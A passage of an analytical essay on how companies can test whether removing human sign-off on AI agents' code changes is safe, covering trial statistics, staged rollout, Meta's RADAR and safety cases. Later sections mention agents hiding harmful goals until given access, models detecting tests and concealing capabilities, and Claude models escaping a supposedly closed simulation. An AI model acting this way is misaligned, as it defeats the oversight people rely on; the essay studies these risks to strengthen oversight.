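The company then has to confirm that review stopped in the group whose changes were supposed to skip approval. If engineers still look over 40 percent of those changes, and catch as much as usual, a true increase of 0.3 points will show up as 0.18. The study could then pass even though the real harm exceeds the margin.

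A study also has to confirm that review really happened in the group that kept human sign-off, which can't be assumed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects and found that someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate was below 30 percent for accounts that submit very large numbers of changes.

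A formal review may also involve little scrutiny. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat. A study of removing review at such a company would compare no review with hurried review, so finding no harm wouldn't show that careful review is useless. The company might do better to review fewer changes more carefully.

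Independent assessors should judge the harm without knowing which group a change came from, so the company has to remove approval marks and reviewers' comments from what they see. Checking all 77,700 changes in the smaller version of the study at 15 minutes each would take ten people about a year. It would be less work to investigate every change that led to an outage, a reversal or a repair, and to check a random sample of the rest for hidden errors. The sample can't be too small, because even if the assessors find no serious errors in 2,000 changes, such errors could still affect 0.15 percent of the changes the sample was drawn from, which is most of the 0.2-point margin.

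Finally, the company should judge each difficulty level separately and end approval only at the levels that pass, because an average can obscure harm on the hardest tasks. Suppose the hardest tenth of tasks have a 5 percent error rate, and dropping approval raises it to 6.5 percent but doesn't affect other tasks. The overall error rate would rise by only 0.15 percentage points, which is within the margin, even though errors on the hardest tasks would be 30 percent more frequent. To test the hardest tasks alone with a margin of one percentage point, the company would need about 7,500 of them in each group.

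### What an error-free run proves

Companies often offer simpler evidence, a run of cases without errors. By the standard calculation, after *n* independent cases with no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by *n*, with 95 percent confidence. With no errors in 250 cases, the number in the first stage of Utah's prescription pilot, the rate could be as high as 1.2 percent. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 cases without an error.

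A company can also get an error-free run by trying repeatedly. An agent with a true error rate of 1 percent has about an 8 percent chance of completing 250 cases without an error. If the company adjusts something after each failure and restarts the count, it can expect an error-free run about once in every twelve tries, even if none of the adjustments helped. The company should therefore report every attempt.

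Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asked how far a clean result should change someone's mind about whether a model produces harmful output at a certain rate or at half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 percent, 458 prompts with no harmful output cut the odds of the higher rate against the lower one by a factor of ten. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, 520 such prompts lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50 percent to 44 percent.

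A clean record is good evidence against common errors but very weak evidence against rare ones. Kaur found that when harm is common, one observed failure can be weaker evidence than a clean test. But when harm occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000, one failure in 520 prompts provides about 26 times as much evidence as a clean test.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future work. If 30,000 clean cases come in groups of 50, with a correlation of 0.05 within each group, they provide about as much evidence as 8,700 independent cases and rule out only rates above about 1 in 2,900. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), on statistical limits for the risk from AI agents, warns that such limits depend on assumptions that audits don't test, and that people may misuse them as unconditional claims of safety.

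### Removing approval in stages

A company can remove human approval in stages and put it back if errors rise.

| Stage | What happens | What returns the work to full approval |
|---|---|---|
| Silent comparison | Engineers still approve every change, and the company records what the agent would have released without them | Full approval is still in place |
| Easy tasks | A random half of the easy, reversible changes skip approval | Serious errors exceed a preset limit |
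| Wider removal | All changes at the levels that passed skip approval, and examiners audit a random sample | The audit reaches a preset number of errors |
| New model | Engineers approve the new model's changes until it has passed too | Any change of model |

The silent comparison is safe, takes few resources, and shows which errors the engineers catch. Only the later stages can show how people behave once approval is no longer required. An engineer who knows that nobody will check the result may write more careful instructions for the agent, or may give it harder work because doing so has become so convenient.

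The audits matter most after the study ends, when no one else is looking for errors. Suppose 7,000 changes a month skip approval and examiners check a random 350 of them. If 1 percent of changes contain serious errors, the examiners will find three or four in an average month. If the rate doubles, they will find about seven. A rule that restores approval whenever they find seven or more would give a false alarm about one month in fifteen and would catch a doubling within two months about 80 percent of the time. A larger sample would allow both fewer false alarms and more reliable detection.

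The company needs to decide in advance which results would make it restore human approval. By the time errors rise, it will have moved its reviewers to other work, and the people who argued for dropping approval will have good reasons to think the bad month was unusual. The Medicare rule, by contrast, doesn't specify any result that would require a governor to withdraw an opt-out.

Recent proposals for AI agents agree on much of this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from AI companies, governments and universities, includes a companion report on managing agents. The Consensus recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, reassessing agents while they operate, and monitoring them without depending on their own reports. It doesn't specify how much reliability is enough, and it acknowledges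 that governance lags behind the autonomy that companies already grant agents.

Other proposals describe the steps in more detail. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent gains autonomy one skill at a time. Each promotion needs evidence and a person's recorded permission, while demotion is automatic when quality drops. This asymmetry is sensible because a wrong promotion may lead to the loss of a customer's data, while a wrong demotion only adds some reviewing time. *Soei* (2026) sets out five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended, and demotes an agent if its scores worsen after a model upgrade.

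*Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) proposes a similar sequence for agents that analyze satellite images in a crisis. The agent first has to pass benchmark tests of whether it succeeds repeatedly at the same task and declines to answer when it should. It then works through past emergencies and runs silently alongside human analysts, and it acts without approval only on minor tasks such as screening out cloudy images. The paper reports that no agent has formally passed the first step, because no benchmark yet reports both measures. It leaves the passing thresholds to users, which is reasonable because they know the consequences of errors, but it also lets them choose thresholds their agent already meets.

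*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that a person be able to override a high-risk AI system, but not that a person be present. A company could comply without anyone looking at most outputs, so the rule gives it no reason to run a study before ending sign-off.

Meta already uses a system, RADAR, that lets some changes go into use with no human review. An AI tool makes many of these changes from standard instructions for each type of task. Each set of instructions must qualify separately, with no production incidents in the past 60 days and few reversed or rejected changes. Meta also caps the number of changes per day and permanently excludes some sensitive areas. By the time of the study, RADAR had examined 535,290 changes and released 331,720.

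Adams and colleagues report that the changes RADAR examined caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. This comparison is weak evidence about whether review matters, because RADAR selects changes that a model predicts to be safe. To illustrate the model's accuracy, they describe flagging the riskiest 10 percent of changes, which catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The other 90 percent would then have about one-thirteenth the incident rate of the flagged changes, whoever reviewed them, and RADAR is often much more selective than that. The one-fiftieth figure also includes changes that RADAR examined but did not release.

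Meta's experts examined every incident and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer", which presumably means that a reviewer would have missed them all. That is more relevant evidence, but the experts may have known which changes had skipped review, and people tend to be generous when judging their own company's system. Meta later relaxed the limit for some changes from the safest 25 percent to the safest 50 percent. It could instead have relaxed the limit for a random half of the eligible changes. With up to 25,000 changes a day passing through RADAR, it would have had a direct answer within weeks.

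### Catastrophic harm

A trial works by letting some errors happen and counting them. This is acceptable when an engineer can reverse a bad change in ten minutes, but not when an agent could destroy a hospital's records and their backups.

The study would also need an impractical number of tasks. Ruling out a catastrophe rate of 1 in a million tasks would take about 3 million tasks without a catastrophe. If the true rate were exactly 1 in a million, the company would have a 95 percent chance of causing at least one catastrophe during the study. Testing in a sealed copy of the system would avoid the damage but require just as many tasks. Kaur calculates that, for any harm rate below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 independent tests without a failure can't halve the odds of that rate relative to a rate half as high.

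An agent with harmful goals that behaves well until it has access to something important would pass every trial that withholds this access. *Position* (2026), a paper on what governments now ask AI companies to prove, argues that behavioral tests can't show that a system has no hidden objectives, though they are often adequate for narrower properties with moderate consequences. This seems right, so passing a trial on routine changes should not count toward permission to make dangerous ones.

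AI companies therefore turn to safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Safety-critical industries developed the method, and they update the document until they retire the system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists seven kinds of evidence that a safety case can include, among them tests, expert judgment, formal proofs and studies of a model's internal workings.

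These kinds of evidence differ a lot in strength, and the strongest is usually a limit on what the agent can do. If the agent has no password for the backups, nobody needs to predict whether it would delete them. Such limits fail when people set them up wrongly, as in the 2026 cybersecurity tests in which Claude models reached the open internet from a simulation that was supposed to be closed, so a company should have someone try to break a limit before relying on it.

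The study would next need to try to provoke the harm deliberately. Suppose, in Kaur's example, that a testing method succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous systems and 10 percent of safe ones. One failed attempt then cuts the odds that the system is dangerous by a factor of nine, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts without harm provide when the harm rate in question is 1 in 1,000. But nobody knows how often a method would succeed against dangerous systems if the harm has never happened, and a model that detects the test may hide what it can do.

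Arguments that a model is incapable of the harm are weaker than they look. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case for the claim that a model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming (secretly working against its developers). One premise was that people under normal oversight at a company can't cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the safety case described its support for this premise as "threat modelling and examples" but contained no formal threat modelling or worked examples. The safety case mainly asserted that overseeing employees has worked in the past. As in the anesthesia dispute, people had assumed that supervision works but hadn't measured whether it does.

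Evidence from inside the model could in principle reveal a hidden goal that no behavioral test would expose. *Position* proposes a pilot program for collecting such evidence, so for now the evidence can support a safety case but isn't sufficient on its own.

Human sign-off is still not a good safeguard against catastrophe. In Anthropic's test, people rejected only 13.6 percent of planted dangerous commands. A company has to justify letting the agent attempt any action that could do irreversible damage on a large scale, whether or not an engineer approves it. If the company allows such an action, it should keep sign-off as one of several safeguards and give the reviewer enough time to read what the agent is about to do.

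### When the model changes before the study ends

An obvious objection is that a model would be replaced before such a study ended. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers made 196,212 changes in 28 months, or about 7,000 a month. At that rate, the smaller version of the example study would take 11 months and the larger one more than three years.

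The objection is weak for large companies. At RADAR's peak of 25,000 changes a day, Meta could fill both groups of the larger study in 11 days. Assessors can start reviewing the changes immediately, though some errors will take months to surface. Smaller companies could pool their results, or the agent's maker could run the study across its customers and let outsiders check it. Pooling works best if the companies use the agent in similar ways, since a result from online shops may not apply to a bank.

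A company also doesn't have to repeat the whole study for each new model. It can give the old and new models the same tasks in a sealed copy of its software and compare their errors. Suppose each model makes serious errors on 1 percent of tasks, and three-quarters of those errors are on the same tasks. If both models do every task, the company needs only about 9,800 tasks to have the usual 80 percent chance of ruling out a 0.2-percentage-point rise in the serious error rate. This comparison can show whether the original study's result is likely to carry over to the new model, but it can't replace that study, because a sealed copy has no real customers.

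Meanwhile, the company can keep the old model for work that skips approval and use the new one only where engineers still check its work. The drawback is that the new model may be better, and engineers will want it everywhere. If the company upgrades too often to measure the model it is using, it doesn't have the evidence for removing sign-off and should limit unreviewed work to changes it can easily undo.
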